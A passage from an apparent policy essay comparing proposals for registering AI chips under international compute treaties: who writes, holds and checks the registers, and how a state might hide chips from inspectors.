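Baker's scheme is stricter than the treaty draft in two respects. Every chip must have a unique identifier, so State H couldn't claim that its own chips had none. States must also register the machines that make AI chips, which could help inspectors check domestic production. State H would write these entries too, but it would probably have bought some of the machines abroad. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. If ASML's records showed a machine that State H had not declared, inspectors would have a reason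 to ask what the machine had produced.

Baker also warns that tolerances add up. Inspectors have to look for both chips at undeclared sites and declared chips that someone has tampered with. If a treaty treated 10,000 unmonitored chips as a serious violation, inspectors couldn't tolerate up to 9,000 of each kind.

The weak point is that the organisation is unnamed. Baker's inspection methods would work much the same under the IAEA, a new agency or a council of two rivals, but the chance of someone suppressing the findings would depend on which body was in charge.

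Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for verifying rules on AI training, which Baker builds on, relies on a directory of chip owners. Inspectors use it to pick chips at random and ask their owners to produce them. If owners brought the chosen chips to a neutral laboratory, inspectors would need to know who owned each chip but not always where it was, so a stolen copy of the directory could be less useful to an air force than a stolen register. But State H could order its cloud companies to leave chips out of the directory as easily as it could leave them out of its own register. With no addresses to visit, inspectors might also take longer to notice the omission.

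### A non-profit keeper

Another proposal would give the register to an international non-profit organisation. This is appealing because chip makers could start reporting to it without waiting for a treaty, and it could take entries from companies in countries whose governments don't talk to each other. But it would have no right to inspect anything, and it would be subject to the law of the country where it kept its office and computers.

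A non-profit chip register with servers in Virginia or Shanghai could face government orders like those given to SWIFT, the banks' messaging network. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain records of international payments from SWIFT's American data centre, and the public learned of it only in 2006. In 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks after the European Union ordered it to.

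Such bodies can sometimes resist pressure. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, to help remove Russian domains, and ICANN refused. But a foreign government's request is easier to refuse than an order from an American court.

A non-profit would help against State H mainly by holding sellers' lists. The seller would record each chip when shipping it, and State H's ministry could not change the entry. State H's own chip factory would have no reason to join.

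### An American register of exported chips

Avellar and Grunewald's 2026 paper on export checks includes a proposal for a registry of exported chips at the US Commerce Department. This is the proposal closest to existing practice, since the department already receives exporters' filings and issues licences. To turn shipment records into a register of current holdings, the department would have to require foreign owners to report resales and moves, and its main means of enforcing this would be to threaten to cut off supplies.

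State H could not edit a register kept by American officials and would have to bribe them to corrupt it. But State H could still tell its cloud companies to report that 5,000 chips were in place when they were somewhere else.

A register of exports also omits every chip that never leaves the United States, so it couldn't show China that American companies were keeping to a limit. It would work better as one of several sellers' lists in an international system.

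### Custody questions that remain open

| Proposal | Who writes | Who holds | Who checks | Who approves transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Each state | A technical body, with copies for the United States and China | Member states, coordinated by the technical body | The technical body, subject to either power's veto |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Each state | An international agency | The agency | The agency |
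| Baker | Each state | An unnamed international organisation | Inspectors | Nobody |
| US export registry | Exporters and foreign owners | The US Commerce Department | American officers or auditors | The Commerce Department, through licences |

In the three international schemes, the state writes the entries. There seems to be little work from 2026 on whether that is wise. Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether inspectors could find hidden chips, but not who would keep the list of declared ones. The UN board's brief mentions a host government and an international body as options but does not choose between them.

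The proposals also do not fully settle what happens to the register if a member leaves. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the state must hand over its covered clusters or make them permanently unusable. Inspectors could use the state's last register to check that it had done this for every declared chip. But a state that had hidden 20,000 chips would keep them and would no longer have to admit inspectors.

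Governments might also begin without any international keeper. In one hypothetical path, the United States and China would first track chips at home, then confidentially tell each other every year the locations and sizes of their main data centres. Each would write its own list and hold the other's, as under a bilateral missile treaty.
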